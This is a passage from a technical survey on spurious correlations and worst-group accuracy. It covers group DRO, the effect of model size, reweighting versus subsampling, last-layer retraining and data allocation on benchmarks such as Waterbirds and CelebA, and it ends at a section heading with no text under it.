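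Some groups have a high loss that no model could lower. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group photographed with bad cameras. Group DRO would concentrate on that group and make small gains there, while performance on every other group fell toward the same level. They recommend first training a model on each group alone to find the best loss r_g it can achieve, and then minimizing the largest excess, L_g − r_g. Subtracting r_g lowers the priority of inherently hard groups, whereas the allowance for small groups raises the priority of small ones. Zhang and colleagues instead propose minimizing the mean loss of the k worst groups, so that a single outlier can't dominate.

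A small group's training examples may also represent its population poorly. Group DRO treats them as representative, but 56 images can't cover all the variation among waterbirds on land. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the adversary also shift the examples within a group by a distance proportional to 1/√n_g, which allows larger shifts for smaller groups. They measure this distance in the network's internal representation of the images, not in pixels. To test the method, they redistributed minority examples so that the training and test sets contained different kinds. They report that existing robust methods consistently failed under such shifts, while theirs still performed well.

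## 2020: why larger models did worse on minority groups

The 2019 experiments varied the strength of regularization but not the size of the network. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues compared small and large models on CelebA and Waterbirds. The larger models had lower average error, as larger networks usually do, but higher worst-group error, even though the training objective gave every group equal weight. Sagawa and colleagues propose that a large model can rely on the spurious feature and memorize the few training examples that contradict it.

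### Worst-group error at different sizes

The main experiments all use reweighting, which is simpler to analyze than group DRO. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet10, a smaller relative of ResNet50, at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed, pretrained ResNet18 and computed random combinations of its outputs, varying the number of combinations up to 10,000. They trained only a linear classifier (logistic regression) on these random features.

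| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide networks that fit all the training data | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Classifier with 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Classifiers that fit all the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training example from those groups correctly.

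With ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. The larger models therefore lost mainly the benefit of reweighting. On this evidence, a developer who trains on the average loss loses little worst-group accuracy by choosing a larger model.

A strong ℓ2 penalty lowered the worst-group error of the large reweighted models and raised their average error, in line with the 2019 results. With this penalty, larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones on Waterbirds, but a narrow network still had the lowest on CelebA.

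The small models show that the data contain a pattern that works reasonably well in all groups. A large model could learn the same pattern and memorize the examples the pattern gets wrong, which would also bring its training error to zero. The question is why training instead produces a model that does worse on minority groups.

### Two conditions in the data

Sagawa and colleagues looked for the cause in simulated data, where they could change one property at a time. Each of the 3,000 examples has a label and a spurious attribute, both either +1 or −1. The two agree in 90% of the examples (the majority groups) and disagree in the rest (the minority groups). The model's input is 100 noisy copies of the label, with a noise variance of 100, and 100 noisy copies of the attribute, with a noise variance of 1. Averaging 100 copies divides the noise variance by 100, so the model can estimate the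 label with a standard deviation of 1 and the attribute with a standard deviation of 0.1.

These data reproduced the pattern. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while very large models leveled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

Larger models had higher worst-group error only when the data had two properties. First, the majority groups had to make up a large share of the data. When groups were equal in size, large models had lower worst-group error than any small model. Second, the spurious feature had to be no noisier than the core feature. Average error fell with model size in every setting.

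### Counting the examples to memorize

A hypothetical training set of 3,000 examples, 30 of them from minority groups, shows why both conditions matter. The core feature is the label plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it has the wrong sign on about 16% of examples in every group. The spurious feature has almost no noise.

A model that relies on the spurious feature gets the 2,970 majority examples right and has to memorize the 30 minority examples. A model that relies on the core feature has to memorize about 476 examples. Both reach zero training error, but memorization doesn't help on new examples, where the first model gets nearly every minority example wrong and the second gets about 16% wrong in each group. If training favors the model that memorizes least, it will produce the first model.

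| Minority examples out of 3,000 | To memorize, using the spurious feature | To memorize, using the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 476 |
| 300, as in the simulation | 300 | 476 |
| 1,500, equal groups | 1,500 | 476 |

The spurious feature also loses its advantage if it is as noisy as the core feature. It then points to the wrong label on 16% of the majority examples as well. With 30 minority examples, a model that relies on it has to memorize about 497 examples, slightly more than one that relies on the core feature.

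A small model can't memorize, so the objective determines which feature it uses. Under ERM, relying on the spurious feature gives an error rate of 1% on the training data, against 16% for the core feature. Under reweighting, the minority groups carry half the total weight, so the spurious feature gives a weighted error of 50%, and the core feature's is much lower. This explains why, in the experiments, small models do well on the worst group with reweighting and badly without it, while large models do badly either way.

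### Why training favors less memorization

The count assumes that training tends to produce models that memorize few examples. Sagawa and colleagues derive this tendency in a simplified linear setting. Each example consists of one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features whose total variance is σ². The model multiplies each feature by a parameter, adds the products to get a score, and predicts the label from the score's sign.

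When N is very large, the noise features of any two examples form nearly perpendicular vectors, each with a squared length of about σ². The model can therefore memorize an example by adding a multiple of its noise vector to the parameters, which changes that example's score and has almost no effect on the others. Changing one score by c adds c²/σ² to the sum of the squared parameters, and the increases from memorizing several examples add up.

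Training keeps this sum small even without a penalty. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that when a linear model can classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the widest-margin boundary, known as the max-margin classifier. Equivalently, this classifier has the smallest sum of squared parameters among all models that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

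Suppose σ² = 1 and the spurious feature has no noise. With a parameter of 1 on that feature, each majority example scores 1, as required, and each minority example scores −1. Raising a minority example's score from −1 to 1 adds 2² = 4 to the sum, so the total with 30 minority examples is 1 + 30 × 4 = 121. With the core feature alone, each of the 476 misleading examples scores below 0, so raising its score to 1 adds more than 1, and the total exceeds 476, far more than with the spurious feature.

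### Theorem 1

A real classifier can use both features at once, so comparing the two extremes isn't a proof. Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper covers every combination. It assumes that

- the minority groups contain at least 100 examples but make up at most 1 in 2,001 of the data,
- the noise in the core feature has a variance of at least 1,
- the noise in the spurious feature has a variance of at most 1 / (16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples,
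- σ² is at most n_maj / 600².

If N is large enough, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. The theorem also covers a model with no noise features, which cannot memorize. When the minority share is exactly 1 in 2,001, the core variance is 1 and the spurious feature is noiseless, fitting this model with reweighted logistic regression gives a worst-group error below 1/4 once the groups are large enough.

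The first part of the proof limits how much the max-margin classifier can memorize. Sagawa and colleagues construct a model that uses only the spurious feature, with a parameter of about 1.3, and memorizes only the minority examples. The sum of its squared parameters is roughly 1.7 + 6.8 n_min/σ², where n_min is the number of minority examples. The max-margin classifier minimizes this sum, so its total can't be larger. Each majority example whose score it raises by 0.9 or more through memorization adds at least 0.81/σ² to the sum. It can therefore memorize at most about 8.4 × n_min majority examples, which is less than 0.5% of them.

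The second part shows that a model that memorizes so few majority examples must lean on the spurious feature. Let a and b be the parameters on the core and spurious features, let s be the standard deviation of the noise that reaches the score through them, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t. Apart from small correction terms,

error on a minority group ≥ Φ((b − a) / s)

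share of majority examples memorized ≥ Φ((0.1 − a − b) / s)

A larger b raises the error and lowers memorization. Adding the two expressions in parentheses cancels b and gives a sum of at least −2a/s. Since the core feature has a standard deviation of at least 1, s is at least as large as a, so the sum is at least −2. If the memorized share is below about 0.6%, which leaves some room for sampling error, the second expression is at most −2.51. The first must then be at least 0.51, which corresponds to an error of about 69%. The error remains above 2/3 after including the correction terms.

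For small models, the effects of the majority and minority groups on the spurious parameter b cancel exactly in the expected reweighted loss, so the best value of b is zero. The classifier then uses only the core feature and has an error of 16% in every group. The bound of 1/4 allows for estimation error.

The theorem's conditions are far more extreme than those in the image datasets. With the minimum of 100 minority examples, the theorem requires at least 200,000 majority examples and a spurious variance below about 0.004. In Waterbirds, the two minority groups together make up 5% of the training data, a hundred times the share that the theorem allows. The theorem proves that the mechanism can make a large model worse than guessing, but it doesn't establish whether the same mechanism explains the results on photographs.

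### How far the explanation fits real networks

Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in their explanation, which is that the spurious feature need not be less noisy than the core feature. A core feature might predict the label very accurately but be more complicated, so training doesn't favor it.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulate data in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly. The spurious feature agrees with the label in only 90% of the training examples, but it has a larger scale, so gradient descent learns it faster. If the examples have no individual noise, the model first relies on the spurious feature, then has to use the core feature to fit the minority examples, and ends up classifying new examples from all groups correctly. When each example has its own noise, the model fits the minority examples through that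 noise instead. The training loss approaches zero before the model has learned to use the core feature, so it fails on new minority examples. A noisy core feature is therefore only one way to get the 2020 result, though in both accounts the harm depends on the model's ability to memorize.

Evidence from inside a trained network is suggestive but weaker. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for the neurons (here, whole channels) that store minority examples in a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds. Setting up to three selected neurons to zero changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points in a minority group, but by no more than about 2 points in either majority group. Test accuracy stayed relatively stable, as expected if the neurons held information about particular training pictures. However, the network's training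 accuracy on the minority groups was only 48% for landbirds on water and 70% for waterbirds on land, so the experiment concerns partial memorization and doesn't directly test a network with zero training error.

### Why reweighting doesn't change the limit

In the linear setting, the result for large models applies equally to ERM and reweighting, because both lead to the same max-margin classifier. This happens because the logistic loss and its gradient are both close to exp(−m) for a well-classified example with score m on the correct side. As training continues, all the scores grow, and the examples with the lowest scores, which lie nearest the boundary, soon dominate the gradient.

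Multiplying an example's loss by 256 gives 256 × exp(−m) ≈ exp(−(m − 5.5)), which has the same effect as lowering the example's score m by 5.5. This offset stays fixed while the scores grow without limit, so it affects the boundary's direction less and less. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove that for linear classifiers on separable data, any fixed weights between two positive bounds leave the boundary's limiting direction unchanged and affect only the speed of convergence. If no linear boundary can separate all the data, the weights do influence the final solution, which fits the behavior of the small models.

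Group DRO changes its weights during training, so this proof doesn't directly cover it. But its failure on CelebA with default settings in 2019 is what one would expect if it behaved similarly.

Training can take many steps to get close to the limit. Soudry and colleagues show that the parameters after t steps are approximately the max-margin solution multiplied by log t, and that the distance between their direction and the max-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Even after a million steps, the lowest scores in a linear model are only around 14, so an offset of 5.5 still matters.

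The effect of reweighting also fades slowly in experiments with deep networks. Byrd and Lipton, whose cat and dog classifiers eventually lost the effect of their class weights, also trained BERT to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically train BERT on such a task for three or four. A developer who trains briefly can therefore see a clear effect from reweighting that longer training could remove.

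Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain how loss weights affect early training. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without loss weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare digits by step 150, but it could tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With loss weights, it had made balanced progress on all of these distinctions by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, telling the rare digits apart takes √10 (about 3.2) times as long as telling the common ones apart, and weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the times equal. The final solution is the same with or without loss weights. Their example has rare classes and no spurious feature, but it shows how early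 stopping can preserve a benefit that full training removes.

The max-margin result also depends on the loss and the training algorithm. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) finds that it holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall off quickly, including the logistic loss, but not for losses with heavier tails. Many developers train with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches a classifier that maximizes a different kind of margin, where a model's size is measured by its largest single parameter instead of the sum of its squared parameters. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), this holds only without the small constant that Adam normally adds to avoid dividing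 by zero. With the constant, Adam approaches the ordinary max-margin classifier. Both kinds of margin depend on where the examples lie, which suggests that the effect of weighting examples would fade under Adam too. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they trained with Adam.

### Throwing data away

If models rely on the spurious feature because the majority is so large, removing most of the majority should help. If the 30 minority examples in the 3,000-example training set are split into two groups of 15, subsampling cuts each of the two majority groups to 15 as well, leaving 60 examples. A model that uses the spurious feature still has to memorize the 30 minority examples, but one that uses the core feature now has to memorize only about 10 examples. Reweighting leaves all 476 misleading examples in the training set, and a model with zero training error has to fit every one of them,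 regardless of how the examples are weighted.

Sagawa and colleagues found that, with subsampling, larger models had lower average error and lower worst-group error on the two image datasets and the simulated data. The table shows the results for CelebA, where subsampling kept 3.4% of the training data, about 5,500 pictures.

| Method on CelebA | Share of data used | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
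|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, reweighting | 100% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, subsampling | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Large network, ERM | 100% | 4.6% | over 50% |

Byrd and Lipton had already noticed a difference between the two remedies. Removing training pictures of cats or dogs clearly changed how often their networks predicted each class, but weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance.

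Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, offer a second explanation that doesn't require memorization. The position of a max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples on each side, and a larger sample contains more extreme ones. Suppose two classes differ in a single, normally distributed feature, with 10,000 examples of one class and 100 of the other. On average, the most extreme example of the large class lies 3.85 standard deviations from its mean, compared with 2.51 for the small class. The boundary runs midway between the two extremes, so it sits about 0.67 standard deviations too close to the small class. Subsampling the large class to 100 examples removes the shift. Imbalanced groups within a class tilt the boundary in a similar way. If the feature is uniformly distributed, its values have a hard limit, so both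 samples reach nearly the same extremes and subsampling makes no difference. Whether discarding data helps therefore depends on the tails of the distribution as well as the group sizes.

Subsampling increased average error. On CelebA, it was 11.1% for the large subsampled network and 4.6% for the large ERM network trained on all the pictures. According to Sagawa and colleagues, large models and full use of the data both reduce average error, but with the training methods they tried, low worst-group error seemed to require giving up one of them.

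## 2021 to 2026: how far the model-size finding holds

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues described a tradeoff between using a large model and using all the data. Later studies support only part of that conclusion. Reweighting and group DRO still lose much of their effect when a network trains until it fits every example. But under ERM, a larger network usually does no worse on its worst group than a smaller one, and larger pretrained networks often do better, especially when the data-balancing method suits the dataset.

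### Adaptive weights can lead to the same model

Xu and colleagues proved that weights don't affect a linear classifier's final boundary, but their proof covers only fixed weights, and group DRO changes its weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to any procedure that gives each training example a weight at every step and lowers the weighted average loss. This includes ERM, reweighting, CVaR and group DRO.

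The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. The gradient on one example is the input multiplied by the current error, so each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. The example weights change the size of these multiples but can't add a new direction. Suppose there is one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2, and the parameters start at (0, 0). Both (1, 1) and (2, 0) fit the example, but every update moves along (1, 1), so training can fit it only at (1, 1), whatever the weight. With n linearly independent inputs, exactly one of the points that training can reach fits all n examples, so every procedure that brings the training error to zero ends there. In a test with six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ERM, reweighting and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters.

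With the logistic loss, a linear model approaches the max-margin classifier, provided each example's weight settles at a positive value. Zhai and colleagues also study very wide fully connected networks. With squared loss, the weighted and ERM networks' predictions become identical as the width grows.

A weak penalty barely changes this result. If the penalized network's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most the order of √ε. For a training loss of 0.0001, that is a difference of order 0.01. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data, as it was in the successful experiments of 2019.

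These theorems apply to models that are trained indefinitely and are either linear or so wide that they behave almost linearly. They don't explain the 2019 Waterbirds result, where group DRO was 17 points ahead of ERM even though both networks fitted every training image. Zhai and colleagues accept that weighting methods with early stopping can beat ERM on some easy tasks, but they point to benchmark studies of real applications in which even early stopping brought no significant improvement.

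### Why the tail of the loss matters

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of importance weighting to the loss function rather than the size of the model. The logistic loss has an exponential tail, so a weight of 256 has about the same effect as lowering the score m by 5.5, which matters less as m grows. They propose a loss that falls off as a power of 1/m beyond a chosen threshold. If it falls off as 1/m, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the score by 256, since 256/m = 1/(m/256), and this matters as much at large scores as at small ones.

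A rough calculation shows how the weights then affect the model. In a very large linear model, whose inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, an example's score depends almost entirely on how much of that example training has added to the parameters. The size of each addition is proportional to the weight times the slope of the loss, w/m². In the long run the score is proportional to this quantity too:

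m ∝ w / m², so m³ ∝ w

An example with weight 8 ends up with twice the score of an example with weight 1 and contributes twice as much to the parameters. Under the logistic loss, the ratio of the two scores approaches one and the examples contribute equally.

If one class has ten times as many examples as the other, each minority example must contribute ten times as much for the classes to have equal influence. Because of the cube, that takes a weight of 10³ = 1,000, whereas inverse-frequency weighting would use 10. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes whose examples cluster around perpendicular centers, with both classes equally common in the test data. With weights close to the cube of the imbalance, the test error approaches zero under conditions where the max-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more. The minority center has little effect on the max-margin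 classifier because majority examples outnumber minority ones.

They also tested the loss on networks that had reached 100% training accuracy without regularization. One task was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs. The other was classifying hair color on 2% of CelebA, where the smallest group had 33 pictures. Over ten runs per setting, reweighting worked significantly better with the slower-falling loss than with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which has an exponential tail. Accuracy on balanced test data improved by up to nine points. Raising the weights to a power (1.5 for cats and dogs, 2 for CelebA) further improved results with the slower-falling loss but made little difference with cross-entropy.

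Weighting can therefore work in a network that fits all its training data, and the theorem for the logistic loss doesn't rule this out. Zhai and colleagues list this alternative loss as one way around their result, alongside pretraining and losses that demand wider margins for small groups. Its practical advantage is less certain. Subsampling with ordinary cross-entropy was a strong competitor on both datasets, and a loss that rescales the scores by class scored two points higher on the animal dataset after extensive tuning. On CelebA, early stopping brought the two losses close together.

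### Model size under average loss

In the 2020 experiments, larger models did worse under reweighting, while ERM did badly at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) looked at ERM more closely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of three families of image networks and of BERT, and trained each version to convergence with both pretrained and random initialization. The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two on CelebA: hair color with gender as the spurious feature, and lipstick with earrings as the spurious feature.

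Larger models did not do worse on the worst group in any of these settings, but they did better only when pretrained. Worst-group error fell steadily as pretrained networks grew on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it was about 18% lower for ResNet152 than for ResNet18, both pretrained. Size made no significant difference on the CelebA tasks, or on any of the datasets when networks started from random parameters.

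Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO when group labels are available and larger pretrained models when they are not. However, they kept the training settings the same within each series of model sizes. Their ERM comparison figure for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 39.5%, while Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% by tuning ERM. The experiments therefore don't show how much a larger model helps once the network is well tuned.

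### Balancing and long training

Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing by group with balancing by class, which needs no group labels on the training data. Their reweighting draws examples from small groups or classes more often, which on average has the same effect as multiplying the loss on those examples. The table shows their results averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the dataset of online comments.

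| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 39 |
| Reweighting by class | No | 76.2% | 39 |
| Subsampling by class | No | 69.6% | 19 |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 78.4% | 33 |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 39 |

Without MultiNLI, subsampling by group averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest trying subsampling by group first, partly because its accuracy stayed stable in long training runs. With reweighting and group DRO, worst-group accuracy often peaked early and then declined.

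Early stopping makes reweighting resemble subsampling. The best group-reweighted network on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs, or about 3,600 draws from each group. By then it had trained on each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 64 times, but had used only about 64% of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Further training would add the remaining landbirds but also repeat the same 56 pictures many more times.

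LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied what happens without early stopping. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with standard settings and class balancing until the training loss was between 0.01 and 0.0001. On CelebA and CivilComments, where the classes are most unequal, worst-group accuracy under reweighting collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. This happened whether they gave the rare class's loss more weight or sampled that class more often. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the small group within the rare class, such as blond men, whose pictures the network sees most often.

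Balancing by group doesn't prevent the collapse. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis by one of LaBonte's co-authors, reports sharp drops on CelebA and CivilComments with both forms of group reweighting. The form that multiplies the loss also led to a collapse on MultiNLI.

Subsampling by class avoided the collapse on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, and group sizes explain why. In CelebA, the rare class is blond hair, so subsampling keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share from 0.9% to about 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, and cutting that class by a factor of 3.31 leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

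LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that removes part of the large class and then samples equally often from each class in the remaining data. When the large class was cut to twice the size of the small one, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.1%, better than with any of the three simple methods. The compromise was also best on CivilComments, but plain subsampling did better on CelebA.

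### Model size with balanced classes

The choice of balancing method also affects whether larger models do better. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image networks with 3.4 to 88 million parameters and BERT models with 4.4 to 109 million. With the right method for each dataset, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among models that didn't. Zhang reports the increase on Waterbirds as 69.2% with the smallest network to 81.1% with the largest. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models had the same or lower worst-group accuracy, with the worst drops on CivilComments.

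Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept rising with model size well after the networks could classify all the training data correctly. On CivilComments it fell slightly beyond that point, and LaBonte and colleagues don't know why the datasets differ. BERT did not fit all the MultiNLI training data at any size, and they think this is why scale helped so much there.

They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with class balancing. On Waterbirds, the benefit of size became much larger. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones. (They describe the 2020 result as one about ERM, but it was the reweighted models that did worse with size.)

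| Study | Training | Larger models on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2020 | Reweighting by group | Worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2020 | Subsampling by group | Better |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM from random parameters | No change |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM from pretrained parameters | Better on two datasets, no change on CelebA |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Pretrained, suitable class balancing | Generally better |
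| LaBonte and colleagues | Pretrained, no balancing or an unsuitable method | No change or worse |

The 2020 finding thus holds for long training on a reweighted loss without strong regularization, a narrower case than the paper's title suggests. The newer studies also cover only classifiers with well under a billion parameters, which are small compared with current language models.

### Retraining only the last layer

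A network that relies on the background might never have learned to recognize the bird, or it might recognize the bird but give that information too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished between these possibilities by training pretrained ResNet50 networks on versions of Waterbirds and then testing them on birds against a plain gray background.

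| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, plain gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94% |
| Plain gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it did worse than guessing on those groups. When the background was removed, it classified birds almost as well as a network trained only on images with gray backgrounds. It had therefore learned the core feature, but the background outweighed that feature in the final prediction.

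Kirichenko and colleagues therefore train a network with ERM on all the data, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common. The last layer is a linear classifier, so refitting it amounts to logistic regression on the features the rest of the network computes. They add a penalty that encourages the new layer to ignore irrelevant features, and average the result over ten random balanced subsets. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

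| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Another experiment used small networks with random starting parameters, because pretraining on a million photographs could have supplied the bird features. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the core feature, a harder object to recognize, in the bottom half. When the top digit always predicted the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear layer still recovered the core feature well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well when it was a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the new layer came close to the best achievable accuracy in every version.

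These results change the explanation of the 2020 finding but don't contradict it. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, the researchers trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, so the failure was in the last layer by design. Kirichenko and colleagues show that fully trained networks often fail in the same place. They cite follow-up work by Izmailov and colleagues, who found that ERM's features were highly competitive with group DRO's. If so, group DRO's advantage on these benchmarks comes largely from how the last layer uses the features.

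Training a new last layer doesn't always stop a network from relying on unwanted features. Networks trained on the photo collection ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. On images where the two conflicted, a standard ResNet50 followed shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images without their natural texture raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

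Refitting the last layer on the original training data worked significantly less well than refitting it on held-out data. Zhang tested three possible reasons for the method's success, and the results supported the one based on group balance. Worst-group accuracy rose as the groups in the held-out data became better balanced. A second possible reason was that the held-out features had escaped "neural collapse", in which all examples of a class end up with nearly the same features, but this collapse appeared only after very long training or not at all. The third was that the new layer approached the max-margin classifier, but this happened far too slowly to explain the gains. Zhang also found that ERM with the best form of class balancing throughout training matched a class-balanced version of last-layer retraining.

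The held-out set also adds minority examples. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. Other methods, including group DRO, use those examples only to choose their settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has labeled examples like these should train on them too. That is sensible, but doing so makes the comparison with group DRO less even.

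### The limit set by the minority sample

Subsampling does well even though it throws away most of the data. Chaudhuri and colleagues had explained how the discarded examples can distort a boundary. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask how much any method could gain by keeping them. They consider label shift, in which one class is rare in training but not in use. The excess risk is a classifier's error beyond that of the best possible classifier. For every learning method, there is some pair of class distributions for which

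excess risk ≥ 1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples doesn't appear, so collecting more of them can't lower the bound. Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples.

The cube root comes from a trade-off in the proof, which divides the inputs into K regions and arrives at a lower bound of

(1 / 288K) × exp(−n_min / 3K³)

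When the number of regions K is small, the minority examples are enough to work out the true distribution, and the exponential factor makes the bound tiny. A large enough K makes the examples insufficient, but each mistake then adds little error because of the factor 1/K. Setting K to about the cube root of n_min balances the two effects. Subsampling achieves the same rate, so in the worst case no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

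The bound is numerically weak. For 56 minority examples, it guarantees an excess error of at least about 0.04 percentage points, so it is more informative about how fast error can fall than about how large it is. It also covers the least favorable distributions, in which majority examples don't help with learning the minority. Real data are often more favorable. The network trained without any waterbirds on land still learned what waterbirds look like from the ones on water, and needed minority examples only to fit its last layer.

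### When balancing helps, and how exact it must be

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a subgroup gains from a larger share of the data. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained classifiers on a fixed number of examples and raised one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The data were colored digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They defined the subgroups by one attribute, such as age or the source of an image, rather than by combinations of attribute and label.

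The effect varied widely. For older patients in the X-ray data, accuracy was the same whether the fine-tuning set contained only such patients or none. In the skin data, accuracy on images from one source was almost ten points lower when the classifier had trained on none of them. Linear fits of accuracy against a subgroup's share of the fine-tuning set had slopes between 0 and 0.14, where 0.14 means a gain of 14 points as the share rises from 0 to 100%. Three common explanations did not predict which subgroups would benefit: rarity in the original training data, poor accuracy before fine-tuning, and class imbalance.

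Alloula and colleagues propose that a subgroup's share of the training data matters when the pretrained network represents the two subgroups differently. They prove that, when only the last layer is trained, similar representations limit how much changing the mix can favor one subgroup. If, within each class, the probability that a representation falls in any given region differs by at most 0.02 between the subgroups, then any last layer's accuracy on the two differs by at most two points in each class. Across their datasets, greater separation between the subgroups' representations went with greater sensitivity to the mix. Their regularization experiments give preliminary evidence that the separation causes the sensitivity. Developers could check for this separation before paying for more data from a rare group.

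Where the mix does matter, some unequal mixes do nearly as well as equal shares. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculate the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for each mix of four groups on a grid, assuming normally distributed features and unlimited data. They measure accuracy as the mean of the four group accuracies. When the core and spurious features are equally easy to distinguish, equal shares give 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes reach at least 91.8%.

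Some very unequal mixes do as well as equal shares in this model. Suppose 40% of the pictures show landbirds on land, 40% waterbirds on land, 10% landbirds on water and 10% waterbirds on water. The background then carries no information about the bird, so the best classifier ignores it and is right 92.1% of the time in every group. No mix can beat equal shares here, because the test data are balanced and the model has no sampling error. With real networks and variants of Waterbirds, Pan and colleagues found that many unequal mixes matched equal shares and some did better.

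They also use the model to decide which examples to collect next. The derivative of mean group accuracy with respect to the group shares gives the direction of fastest improvement, which often differs from the direction toward equal shares. In their experiments, following this derivative improved accuracy faster for some starting mixes. They use the mean because worst-group accuracy has no derivative where the worst group changes, but directions based on the current worst group led to similar choices.

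## 2021 to 2026: training when the groups are not labelled

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Waterbirds comes with these labels because its makers chose the backgrounds, but on CivilComments someone has to mark which demographic identities each comment mentions. Since 2021, researchers have looked for methods that need few or no group labels for training. Some treat the examples that an ordinary model gets wrong as likely members of the rare group. Others label a small sample and predict the groups of the remaining examples. Most of these methods still use group labels in the validation set, and much of their success depends on those labels.

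### Just Train Twice

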